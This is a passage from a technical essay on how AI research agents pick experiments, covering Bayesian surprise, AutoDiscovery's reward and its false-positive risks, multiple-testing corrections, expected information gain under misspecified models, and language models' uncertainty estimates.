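The table applies this to two models with equal error rates.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation | Both accept the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4.0% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

Lowering the correlation between two models' errors from 0.36 to 0.26 removes about a sixth of the errors they share, while halving the error rate removes more than half. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect from lowering the correlation in 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, shared errors rose slightly. On average, the second model disagreed with the better model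 on only about 40% of the better model's errors.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key. The agent asks both models about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, the check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in their text answers, depending on the dataset.

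The check misses cases in which both models reject the true statement and accept the false one, because their answers are then just as consistent as those of two models that are right. To find such errors, an agent would have to use part of its budget to test claims on which its models already agree.

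## Does rewarding changes of belief lead to real discoveries?

Ensemble disagreement points to questions on which an agent's beliefs might change. Bayesian surprise measures how much they did change once a result came in. Itti and Baldi (2005), in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, defined it as the divergence between an observer's beliefs before and after it sees some data D:

S(D) = ∫ P(M|D) log₂[P(M|D) / P(M)] dM

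P(M) is the probability the observer gave to each possible model M of the world before seeing the data D (the prior), and P(M|D) is the probability after seeing D (the posterior). If the data don't change any of these probabilities, S is zero.

On the first toss of each of the three coins, S equals the reducible uncertainty calculated earlier: 0 for the fair coin, 0.28 bit for the coin of unknown bias and 1 bit for the one-way coin. Later tosses of the one-way coin add nothing. For the coin of unknown bias, after n tosses the next one adds only about 0.72/n bits on average. A million tosses add up to roughly 9 bits, nearly half of them from the first thousand tosses. If the coin is close to fair, an agent rewarded for prediction error with a logarithmic penalty would collect about a million bits over the same million tosses.

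A result can therefore be very improbable without being surprising in the sense of changing an observer's beliefs. Itti and Baldi describe data that are equally unlikely under two competing hypotheses. Such data are outliers, but they don't help the observer choose between the hypotheses. Similarly, each frame of television static is almost unique, but new frames soon stop changing what the viewer believes. When eight people watched video clips, 72% of their eye movements went to places that a simple model of the image rated as more surprising than average.

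This protection against noise depends on the observer updating its beliefs correctly. The learner in the earlier example, which moves its forecast a fifth of the way towards the outcome after each flip, never settles on a belief about the coin. If it were rewarded for the size of those movements, it could keep collecting rewards by flipping the coin forever.

### Early use in reinforcement learning

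A neural network has too many weights for an agent to compute its exact beliefs about them. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, approximated those beliefs with a separate bell curve for each weight of a network that predicts what the agent's actions will do. After each step, the agent works out how the new observation would change the curves, and its total reward is

r′ = r + η KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

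Here r is the reward from the task, KL is the divergence defined above, and η sets how much curiosity counts.

The team tested VIME on three simulated tasks that gave no reward until the agent had almost succeeded, such as driving a car out of a valley. Agents that explored by adding random noise to their controls almost never reached the goal, and agents rewarded for prediction error also did badly. Agents using VIME reached it in most cases. VIME's reward is also closely related to learning progress, measured as the improvement in how well the model compresses its data. If the approximation of the agent's beliefs is perfect, that improvement equals the divergence VIME rewards with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two versions performed about equally well.

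None of these tasks included a noisy TV, so they don't show whether the approximate version resists noise. VIME also divides each change of belief by the median of recent ones. If all the changes shrink together, the reward stays about the same size, so the agent can't tell from it that little remains to learn.

### How AutoDiscovery chooses hypotheses

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, applied Bayesian surprise to a research agent built from language models. The agent receives a dataset and a budget but no research question. For each hypothesis, it goes through these steps:

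1. It proposes an experiment on the data and a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. It writes and runs Python code for the experiment, then analyses and reviews the results.
3. A language model judges 30 times whether the hypothesis is true or false without seeing the results, and 30 times after seeing them.
4. The system turns these answers into a prior and a posterior belief.
5. If the average belief has moved across 0.5, the hypothesis counts as a surprise and earns a reward of 1. Otherwise it earns 0.

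The beliefs are Beta distributions, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. If k₁ of n answers are "true" before the results and k₂ of n are "true" afterwards, then

prior = Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

posterior = Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + 2n − k₁ − k₂)

The average of a Beta distribution is its first parameter divided by the sum of both. Suppose the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before seeing the results and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The average belief falls from 25/32, or 0.78, to 28/62, or 0.45, so the hypothesis counts as a surprise.

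The posterior average is almost exactly the average of the two polls. The 30 answers given after the results have the same weight whether the dataset has 80 rows or 80,000, so the amount of evidence matters only if it changes the language model's answers.

Agarwal and colleagues explain why they calculated the model's updated belief with a formula instead of asking the model for it. GPT-4o gave a 96% probability to the claim that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its answers fell to 51%, while the formula gave 74%. This supports using the formula, but it also suggests that the model's answers in the second poll depend little on how plausible the claim was to begin with.

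A tree search decides what to investigate next. Each hypothesis is a node, and new hypotheses branch off from earlier ones, with the results along the branch available to the language model. The search favours nodes with a high value of

(surprises in the branch) / N + C √(2 ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the node and its descendants, N_parent is the same count for the node above it, and C is a constant. The first term favours branches that have already produced many surprises, and the second favours branches the search has rarely visited.

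### What it found

The team ran the system on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with a limit of 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler ways of searching, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. When o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, replaced GPT-4o, the tree search did no better than a greedy search that always followed the most rewarding branch.

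These figures count how often the results changed the language model's beliefs, which is what the search was rewarded for. To see whether people would be surprised too, the team recruited raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical field, though not necessarily the dataset's field. Three raters assessed each hypothesis. About two-thirds (67%) of AutoDiscovery's surprises also surprised the raters. When the search instead rewarded hypotheses that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figures were between 11% and 21%.

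This is good evidence that the reward leads to results people don't expect. It doesn't show that the results are true, because a fluke that contradicts common knowledge would also surprise experts. Raters in the paper's survey reported how strongly they believed each hypothesis and weren't asked to check the analysis.

### Chance findings among the surprises

Suppose the agent from the earlier examples has the scores of 100 training runs and looks for patterns in their random seeds. It might check whether even-numbered seeds do better, or seeds that end in 7. If it tests 40 such patterns at the 5% significance level, about two will look real. A discovery agent can therefore waste effort on noise even if it runs each test correctly.

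Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses at the 5% significance level, with an 80% chance (the power) of detecting each real effect.

| Hypotheses that are true | Real effects detected | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 22.5 | 36% |
| 1 in 50 | 8 | 24.5 | 75% |

When most hypotheses are wrong, there are far fewer real effects to find, but the number of false positives hardly changes, so a larger share of positive results is false. A reward for overturning beliefs makes this worse because it favours positive results for claims that seemed improbable.

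A correct Bayesian would allow for this. A significant result is 16 times as likely when the effect is real as when it is not (80% against 5%). It should raise a belief of 10% to 64%, but a belief of 2% to only 25%, which is below the 50% needed for a reward. AutoDiscovery gets this right only if the language model is sceptical enough in the second poll. If 1 answer in 30 is "true" before a significant result and all 30 are "true" after it, the average belief becomes 52% and the agent records a surprise, even though the claim is probably false.

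In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, however, more of the surprises went the other way, from believing a hypothesis to rejecting it. Such a shift risks missing a real effect. Suppose 90% of 500 plausible hypotheses are true, and the agent treats every non-significant result as a refutation. With the same power, it would wrongly reject 90 true hypotheses and correctly reject about 48 false ones, so about 65% of its refutations would be wrong.

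The tree search can add to either kind of error. All 500 hypotheses use the same dataset, and new ones build on earlier results. If older patients in the sample happen to have done unusually well, a hypothesis about patients over 60 and a follow-up about women over 60 may both look significant. The follow-up would then seem to confirm the first result even though both depend on the same accident of sampling. The agent's instructions also encourage it to study subsets of the data and construct new variables, which gives it many more patterns to test.

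### What the paper checked

Two annotators examined 175 hypotheses from one dataset. They judged about 98% of the experiments to be valid tests of their hypotheses, and about 98% of the programs to be faithful to the experiments. But even a valid, correctly programmed test gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is no effect.

The paper reports no attempt to replicate the surprising results on new data and no correction for testing 500 hypotheses, although one example output seems to adjust its significance levels for several tests within a single experiment. The reviewing component has instructions to accept any clear result, whether or not it supports the hypothesis, which should make the system less likely to keep revising an analysis until it gives a supportive result.

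A revised version from February 2026 changed how the system measures beliefs. The language model chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", or declines to comment. The reward depends on the size of the shift in belief, and researchers can choose how much weight the evidence gets. A low weight could make the system more cautious with small datasets, but the revision does not add replication or a correction for testing multiple hypotheses.

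### Surprises that should have been expected

AutoDiscovery originally asked the model for its prior belief about each hypothesis without telling it what earlier experiments had found. This removed one of the main advantages of Bayesian surprise, that the same lesson should be surprising only once.

In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed experts in neuroscience and social science some of the system's surprises along with its most similar earlier findings. The experts judged that the earlier findings were relevant to 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science.

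The team then gave the language model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its prior. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from about 85 to 53. The paper calls the difference "spurious", meaning that those findings were predictable from earlier results, not that they were false.

Using the new measure as the reward made almost no difference to what the search found. The search improved only when the team also changed how the agent selected hypotheses. The new version skips hypotheses if earlier findings have shifted the model's belief in them by more than 0.2, prefers those least like earlier ones, and discards near-duplicates. With a budget of 500, this version found about 31% more results that were still surprising in light of earlier findings.

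These changes reduce repetition, but they also discourage replication. If an agent has already accepted a finding, an experiment that confirms it won't be surprising, so the agent gets no reward for running it. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses that are worth revisiting when there is stronger or conflicting evidence.

### A test by another team

In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) compared AutoDiscovery with their own system and three others on 40 open-ended tasks. A language model gave each claim two scores from 1 to 5, one for how well the evidence supported it and one for how much it added to a basic analysis. The table shows how many claims scored at least 4 on both.

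| System | Claims | Well supported and valuable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain coding agent | 381 | 12.3% |
| AutoDiscovery | 387 | 9.3% |
| StatefulDiscovery | 261 | 24.5% |

StatefulDiscovery keeps a record of competing explanations and checks for artefacts before it accepts a claim. The comparison probably understates what AutoDiscovery can do, because each system could run code only 40 times per task, which left little room for a tree search designed for 500 hypotheses. In addition, the judges assessed whether the analysis supported the claim, not whether the claim would hold in new data.

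One task used records of hurricane names and deaths. AutoDiscovery's biggest surprise came from rejecting its own hypothesis that damage had a U-shaped relationship with how feminine a storm's name was. It also reported that low air pressure and a feminine name together increased deaths. StatefulDiscovery attributed the apparent link between names and deaths to the 1960s, when all the names were female and several storms were catastrophic. Replication alone would not fix this kind of error, because an agent could find the same link in a larger sample from the same years and still be wrong about its cause. Chen and colleagues conclude that AutoDiscovery's reward measures "a model-belief update, not necessarily a scientific surprise".

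### Correcting for many tests

Other research agents also produce too many false positives when they can search freely. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026) tested 11 language models on simulated trials in which the treatment had no effect. Each model tried ten rounds of analysis and saw the estimate and significance level each time. The models reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of trials, about twice the expected 5%. When they had to fix each round's analysis before seeing the next batch of data, the rate fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

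Human researchers can limit this problem by preregistering a study, which means committing to an analysis before they collect the data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this doesn't work when studying a language model that is already available, because a researcher can try the analysis first and register it afterwards. A discovery agent that already has the complete dataset could do the same.

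Statistical corrections need an accurate count of the tests. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, typical systems do not record the comparisons they discard. AutoDiscovery has an advantage because its tree keeps the hypotheses it tested, including those that earned no reward.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 500 tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.01%. In the illustration with 10 true hypotheses, this almost eliminates false positives, but power falls from 80% to about 14%, so the agent would find one or two real effects. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a less strict method that limits the expected share of positive results that are false. With that limit set at 10%, the agent would find two or three real effects.

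An agent can apply Bonferroni's correction to each result as it arrives, as long as it fixes the number of tests in advance. Benjamini and Hochberg's method ranks all the results before accepting any, but a discovery agent has to decide as it goes. Online versions of their method give the agent an allowance for errors that shrinks with each test and partly recovers with each discovery. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) draws on these methods and proposes building statistical safeguards into the software, so that they don't depend on the language model to apply them.

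Agents do not seem to check their results enough on their own. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) tested four coding agents, though not AutoDiscovery, on 40 open-ended tasks. The agents earned 8 to 9 of the 10 points for novelty, but only about 2 of 15 for using controls, 1 to 2 of 15 for testing whether their results were robust, and almost none of the 10 for confirming results in another dataset.

### Treating surprises as a shortlist

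Agarwal and colleagues don't present AutoDiscovery's output as established science. They say they are cautious about such systems being used without guardrails, scepticism and peer review, and warn that the agent sometimes invents variables that are not in the data. They defend the reward by arguing that an agent with no research question needs some way to choose among a vast number of hypotheses, and that human ideas of what is "interesting" are too inconsistent to guide it. They also cite research showing that surprising combinations of ideas tend to have more scientific impact.

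Under this view, a surprise is a reason to investigate further. In the illustration where one hypothesis in 50 is true, the agent gets about 33 positive results, of which 8 are real. If it repeats those 33 tests on new data of the same size, it should keep about 6 real effects and 1 false one, which cuts the false share from 75% to 16%. The repeats add less than 7% to the budget of 500 tests, not counting data collection.

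Often no new data is available. The agent could then search one half of its dataset and use the other half for confirmation, but halving the sample reduces the power of each test from 80% to about 51%, so only two or three of the 10 real effects would pass both tests. With or without new data, the designers would have to reserve part of the budget for replication, because an agent rewarded only for surprise has no reason to replicate its findings.

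## Does planning experiments for expected information avoid noise?

An agent can calculate Bayesian surprise only after it has run an experiment and seen the result. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, showed how to score an experiment in advance, using a measure derived from Shannon's information theory. The score is the expected information gain, which is the Bayesian surprise averaged over all the results the agent thinks it might see. Bayesian optimal design uses it like this:

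1. The agent lists the experiments it could run.
2. For each one, it draws a possible value of the unknown θ from its current beliefs and simulates a result y.
3. It works out how much that result would narrow its beliefs about θ, and averages this over many simulations.
4. It runs the experiment with the highest average, updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and starts again.

For an experiment x, the expected gain is

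EIG(x) = H[θ] − E[H(θ|y,x)] = H[y|x] − E[H(y|θ,x)]

The first version is the expected fall in uncertainty about θ, and the second is the reducible part of the entropy decomposition. If the agent knows that an experiment returns pure noise, the experiment scores zero before the agent has run it.

### A clean experiment and a noisy one

Suppose θ is the advantage of a new training method, and the agent's beliefs about it follow a bell curve with variance s². An experiment returns θ plus bell-curve noise with variance σ². The expected gain is then

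EIG = ½ log₂(1 + s²/σ²)

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent formula for regression, where s² is the variance of the model's prediction at the chosen input. *Certified Bayesian optimal experimental design* (2026) describes maximising the gain as searching for the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

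If the signal and the noise both have a variance of 1, one run gives the agent 0.5 bits of information. If the noise variance is 100, one run gives only 0.007 bits, and the agent would need 100 runs to learn as much as it would from one run of the less noisy experiment. An agent rewarded for prediction error would prefer the noisier experiment, because the expected reward for the first run is 101, compared with 2 for the less noisy one.

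Each run of the clean experiment also yields less information than the last. After 9 runs, the next is expected to yield 0.07 bits, and after 99 runs, 0.007 bits. If the noisy experiment measured a different quantity about which the agent was equally uncertain, the agent would switch to it at this point.

### When the assumed noise is wrong

All of this depends on the agent knowing how noisy each experiment is. Suppose both experiments measure the same θ, and the agent wrongly assumes that the noisy one also has a noise variance of 1. It then expects 0.5 bits from each and has no reason to prefer either. The table shows the result if it happens to pick the noisy one every time.

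| Runs so far | Error the agent expects | Typical actual error | Expected gain from the next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 bits |
| 1 | 0.7 | 5.0 | 0.29 bits |
| 9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.07 bits |
| 99 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.007 bits |

After 99 runs, the agent calculates that its estimate of θ is accurate to within about 0.1, but the estimate is no better than its initial guess. Its 95% interval would contain the true value only about 16% of the time.

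An agent rewarded for prediction error would keep repeating this experiment forever. The agent that plans for information moves on, but with a false answer. The results scatter by about 10 points where the agent expects about 1, which ought to be a warning. However, Sloman and colleagues point out that in a linear model with a fixed noise level, the best next experiment doesn't depend on the results so far, so an agent that treats the noise level as known would keep the same plan.

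Independent errors average out, so more runs would eventually bring the estimate close to the truth unless the runs share an error. If a faulty scoring script adds 2 points to every result, the estimate settles 2 points too high while the agent grows more confident in it.

The opposite mistake, overestimating the noise, can make an agent drop a learnable question. If it believes the clean experiment is a hundred times as noisy as it really is, it expects a run to yield only 0.007 bits of information and may never try one.

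A few repeats can catch an error this large. If the agent runs each experiment three times and compares the scatter, the noisier one will show the larger scatter about 99% of the time if the noise follows a bell curve. Smaller differences take more runs to find. In *Experimental Designs for Heteroskedastic Variance*, Weltz, Fiez and colleagues (2023) choose experiments partly to estimate the noise levels. This greatly reduced the samples needed in tests that included finding the best of several options.

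### When the model has the wrong shape

An agent can know the noise level exactly and still have the wrong model. The best way to learn the slope of a straight line is to take half the measurements at each end of the range, because a change in slope makes the most difference there. If the true relationship is the curve y = x² between 0 and 1, measurements at the two ends lead the agent to the line y = x, which matches the curve only at those ends. Its mean squared error over the whole range is six times that of the best straight line. The agent also has no measurements in the middle that could reveal the curvature.

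Sloman and colleagues tested this in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 steps each. When the agent's model had the right form, planning for information reduced its prediction error faster than choosing inputs at random, but both methods ended up equally accurate. When the agent fitted a straight line to data from a quadratic curve, planning led to worse predictions than random choice. The same happened in a simulation of people choosing whether to accept gambles, where the agent assumed a simpler theory of choice than the one that generated the decisions. In both settings, planning generally did more damage when the model was further from the truth.

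Their simplest remedy was to have the agent assume more noise than there was. In the regression test, raising the assumed noise level tenfold removed the disadvantage. Most of the benefit came from less confident predictions rather than better experiments, since it was almost the same when the agent kept its original choice of inputs. However, assuming more noise makes the agent learn less from each result when its model is right.

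Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, changed how experiments are chosen instead. They multiply the expected gain by two factors. One favours inputs that make the data more like the cases the agent will have to predict. The other favours inputs where new data should push the model's errors in opposite directions, so that they partly cancel. When the model was wrong, this method had the lowest prediction error in all three simulations, which involved fitting a curve, locating the source of a signal and timing blood samples in a drug study.

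Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, later found that Tang's method did much worse than the other methods on their own drug-study problem when the model was wrong. They proposed giving less weight to results that look like outliers, both when the agent updates its beliefs and when it chooses the next experiment. In a test with two hidden signal sources and some corrupted readings, their method located both sources, while standard design failed to do so.

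But the results varied across the four problems. In the drug study, the new method learned more slowly than standard design when there were no outliers. In the search for the signal sources, standard design worked well with a noise model that was only slightly wrong. The new method also has a setting for how strongly each result changes the agent's beliefs, and a poor choice sometimes made predictions worse as more data came in.

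### Planning for the worst case

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the problem as a game against an opponent who may distort the agent's model by a limited amount. The agent picks the experiment that would still teach it the most under the worst distortion. It then updates its beliefs with a weakened version of Bayes' rule:

new belief in θ ∝ (old belief in θ) × p(y|θ)^α

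Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary rule. A smaller α gives each result less weight. For bell-curve noise, an α of 0.1 has the same effect on the update as assuming ten times the noise variance. The table shows the error of the agent's final estimates in two problems where its noise model was wrong.

| Problem | Random experiments, ordinary rule | Standard design, ordinary rule | Robust design and rule, best α tested |
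|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with more extreme values than expected | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.247 |
| A/B test with more variable results than expected | 0.109 | 0.106 | 0.071 |

In the regression, standard design worked well even though its noise model was wrong, and the robust version improved on it little. In the A/B test, which estimates success rates in two groups, standard design was hardly better than random choice, while the robust version cut the error by a third.

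That second result has two limitations. In a comparison of designs for 100 people, the setting with the lowest error put all of them in one group, so the agent could learn nothing about the other group. A less extreme setting split them 18 to 82, and its error was only slightly higher, at 0.075. Also, the best α was known only after the test, but an agent would have to choose it beforehand.

This kind of caution would not help the agent choose between the clean experiment and the noisy one. If it believes both have the same noise, it will discount both equally and still have no reason to prefer either.

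Other researchers look for experiments that could expose a bad model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (Catanach and Das, 2023) scores an experiment by how well it could detect a difference between the model and reality. For the straight line, such a score might favour a measurement in the middle of the range. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, describes a method by Overstall and McGree that simulates results with one model and analyses them with another. An agent could use this to see how its straight line would perform if the truth were a curve, but it would first have to think of the curve. According to the review, researchers also still need to work out how much distortion worst-case methods should allow.

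### Information that does not matter

Even with a correct model, an agent can spend its budget learning true but useless facts. The most common version of expected information gain in machine learning, BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement), measures how much the agent would learn about its model's parameters from a result. *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning* (2025) explains that BALD selects the inputs on which the members of an ensemble disagree most. It values information about every parameter equally, including parameters that don't affect the predictions the agent has to make.

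Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, proposed the expected predictive information gain, or EPIG, to fix this:

EPIG(x) = E[I(y; y*)]

Here y is the result of the experiment, y* is the outcome the agent will need to predict for a randomly drawn case, and the average is over such cases. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) notes that David MacKay introduced the same score under another name in 1992.

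Suppose an agent has to predict a method's scores on benchmark A, but can also run the method on an unrelated benchmark B. Single runs have a noise variance of 1 on both benchmarks. The agent's beliefs about the average score have a variance of 1 for A and 9 for B. BALD scores a run on A at 0.5 bits and a run on B at 1.66 bits, so an agent using BALD runs the method on B. EPIG scores a run on A at about 0.21 bits and a run on B at 0, because no result on B would improve the predictions for A.

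Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG led to better predictions than BALD across a range of datasets and models. But to use EPIG, an agent needs to know which cases it will have to predict, and it may not know this early in a research project.

### Weighing information by the decision

Lindley designed his measure for experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions. If the agent has a decision to make, it can score an experiment by how much better that decision is likely to be:

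value(x) = E[max_a E(U|a,y)] − max_a E(U|a)

U is the payoff. In both terms the agent picks the action a with the highest expected payoff, but in the first it does so after seeing the result y, and in the second without running the experiment.

An experiment's value for a decision can differ greatly from its expected information gain. Suppose the agent expects a new method to beat the old one by 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1. Learning the exact difference would improve the expected score of the method it picks by about 0.2 points. If it instead expects the new method to win by 3 points, with the same standard deviation, learning the difference would add only about 0.0004 points, because it would hardly ever change the choice. Any given experiment has the same expected information gain in both cases.

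It also matters in the earlier example of two benchmarks, where single runs have standard deviations of 5 and 0.5 points. If the agent starts with almost no idea of either average, maximising expected information gain splits its 100 runs about evenly, because halving the variance of an estimate gains half a bit on either benchmark. The two estimates then have a combined variance of about 0.51. This is no better than the 0.50 from following ensemble disagreement, and well above the 0.30 from the best split, which an agent would choose if it planned to reduce the combined variance. Maximising expected information gain therefore keeps an agent away from pure noise, but it doesn't necessarily divide a budget well between questions with different amounts of noise.

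A system trained only to gain information needs a separate step to turn its results into a decision. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design for Decision-Making* (Huang, Acerbi and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to propose experiments that lead to good decisions. *Action-BED* (2026) trains one network to choose the experiments and another to make the final decision. Both methods require someone to specify the payoff, which is easy for a choice between two training methods and much harder for open-ended research.

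### The cost of estimating the gain

Few realistic models allow an exact calculation, so agents usually estimate the gain by simulation within simulation:

EIG ≈ (1/N) Σₙ log₂[ p(yₙ|θₙ) / ((1/M) Σₘ p(yₙ|θₘ)) ]

The agent simulates N results and, for each one, draws another M values of θ to estimate that result's overall probability. If N and M are both 1,000, scoring one candidate experiment takes about a million model evaluations.

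The estimate is also too high on average, because the logarithm of an average over a limited sample tends to fall below the logarithm of the true average. This bias is worst for very precise experiments. If θ can be anything from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, about 400 of 1,000 random values of θ will fall within two standard deviations of a typical result. With a standard deviation of 0.0001, usually none will. *On Estimating the Gradient of the Expected Information Gain* (2023) used both noise levels in a test problem and found it impractical to get reliable estimates with this method at the lower one.

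Random error in the estimates is also a problem, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high. In a regression problem with ten design variables, Abdulsamad and colleagues found that an optimiser that maximised the estimates directly fell about 10% short of the best achievable gain. Simulating 16 times as many results reduced the shortfall by only about 14%. A policy that chose designs at random, favouring those with higher estimates, fell only about 2.5% short.

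### Twenty questions with a language model

The methods so far need a model that gives probabilities for every possible result. For many research questions no one has written such a model, but a language model can supply rough probabilities for almost anything. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used this to choose questions. Unlike AutoDiscovery, BED-LLM scores each question before asking it:

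1. The language model lists hypotheses and discards any that conflict with earlier answers.
2. It proposes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, it gives the probability of each answer under each hypothesis.
4. The system uses these probabilities to estimate each question's expected gain, and asks the question with the highest.

Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the last step with a game in which the system has to identify a famous person. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal would reveal little about who they are. The answer has an entropy of 0.89 bits, but it would still have an entropy of 0.88 bits if the system knew the person's identity, so the expected information gain is 0.01 bits. Asking whether the person is European has an expected gain of 0.80 bits, although the entropy of the answer is only slightly higher, at 0.97 bits.

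They tested the system on 20 Questions with six language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The three target sets were 100 animals, 100 celebrities and 100 things. Another language model answered the questions. The table gives the success rate averaged over the 18 combinations of model and target set.

| How the system chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model simply asked a question | 30% |
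| The model reasoned step by step first | 40% |
| The model judged which candidate question was most informative | 39% |
| Most even split of the hypotheses | 55% |
| Highest total entropy | 58% |
| Highest expected information gain | 71% |
| Highest expected gain, without discarding conflicting hypotheses | 27% |

Subtracting the noise raised the success rate by 13 points compared with using total entropy, and required no additional calls to the language model. In the last row, which omits the check against earlier answers, the same formula did slightly worse than simply asking. Choudhury and colleagues found that even GPT-4o often proposed hypotheses that contradicted what it had learned, and became confident too early.

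The team also had the system recommend films to 200 simulated users after asking each one five questions. Answers about taste are less predictable than answers about animals, and choosing questions by total entropy was no better than letting the model choose its own. Choosing them by expected information gain led to higher-rated recommendations than either. The improvement was clearest when the questions and answers came from different types of model, which is closer to questioning a real person.

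### Language models as experimenters

Scientific experiments often return noisy numbers rather than the definite answers of Twenty Questions. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides ten simulated environments based on scientific models, from the spread of an infection to the growth of a falcon population. An agent chooses up to ten experiments, sees the results and then makes predictions. Because the designers know the true model, they can calculate the expected information gain of each experiment and compare it with the best of 100 random ones.

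GPT-4o chose the most informative experiments of the six language models tested, but its predictions varied widely. In the table, an agent that always guessed the average would score zero, and lower scores are better. Box's Apprentice is a version of GPT-4o that also writes and fits statistical models. Each score is the average of five runs in which the agent knew what it was studying.

| Environment | GPT-4o, no experiments | GPT-4o, ten experiments | Box's Apprentice, ten experiments |
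|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon population | 1.95 | −0.57 | 0.04 |
| Spread of an infection | 0.54 | −1.06 | −1.02 |
| Survival after a mastectomy | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Choices between sooner and later rewards | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.17 |

In the last two environments, GPT-4o's predictions were worse after ten experiments than before any. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that in the rewards task it read too much into a few observations. Language models also often predicted better when the instructions left out what the numbers meant. When told what the numbers meant, they sometimes made a strong assumption, such as that a signal faded evenly around a central point, and did not revise it when the data disagreed. Box's Apprentice tended to choose models that were too simple, including straight lines for curved relationships. Good experiments cannot make up for an overly simple model, and an agent that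 used one to plan its next experiment could repeat the mistake that Sloman and colleagues described.

Newer systems separate proposing equations from evaluating them. In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and Choi, 2026), a language model proposes families of equations, and ordinary numerical software fits them and weighs them by the evidence. The system picks the experiment expected to give the most information about both the right family and its parameters. It then gives the language model the updated probabilities and the pattern of remaining errors to help it propose better equations. On four benchmarks, this system predicted more accurately than other language-model agents and found the exact form of the equation more often.

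The remaining errors can reveal a wrong model only if the agent has taken measurements where the model fails. In the example of the line and the curve, the line fails in the middle of the range, where an agent planning for information about the line would never measure. Sloman and colleagues therefore suggest adding some exploratory trials. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026), another system that combines a language model with Bayesian design, begins each of its BoxingGym runs with a few random experiments.

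## Do language models know which gaps in their knowledge they could close?

BED-LLM chose its questions using a language model's own probabilities. An agent that relies on such probabilities also needs to know whether a 50% forecast reflects true randomness or a missing fact that a single run would supply.

### Ten answers to two questions

Suppose an agent asks a language model ten times to name a prime number below 30, and ten times to name the winner of an obscure chess tournament from the 1950s. The model gives ten different answers to each question. Its answers to the first are the ten primes below 30, so all of them are right. Its answers to the second are guesses naming ten different players, so at least nine are wrong. Yet both sets of answers have the same entropy, log₂10, or about 3.3 bits.

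Sampling repeatedly from one model shows only its overall prediction, whose entropy is the total uncertainty H[y]. The reducible part measures how far that prediction would move if the model learned something, which the samples don't show. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* points out that the probability of a whole answer and the entropy of each word can't separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty either. Semantic entropy, a popular refinement, groups answers that mean the same thing before measuring their spread. It would merge "7" with "seven", but it would still count ten different primes as ten different answers.

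*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that the usual uncertainty scores work best when each question has one right answer and missing knowledge is the only source of doubt. When a question has many right answers, the scores for correct responses rise and overlap more with those for wrong ones. When a question is ambiguous, models tend to pick one reading and answer it confidently, which makes the score too low. An agent that ranked questions by these scores would therefore study some that it could already answer and overlook some that it had not properly defined.

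### Predicting what a larger model would know

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, used a larger model as a stand-in for the truth. The text "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one natural continuation, while "Vänern is" has many, and a small model may be unsure about both. They separated such cases as follows:

1. They ran a language model with 7 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles that were too new to be in its training data, and picked out the tokens (words or parts of words) that it was unsure about.
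2. They ran a larger model on the same text. If it was almost certain of the next token, they counted the small model's doubt as reducible. If it was about as unsure as the small model, they counted the doubt as noise.
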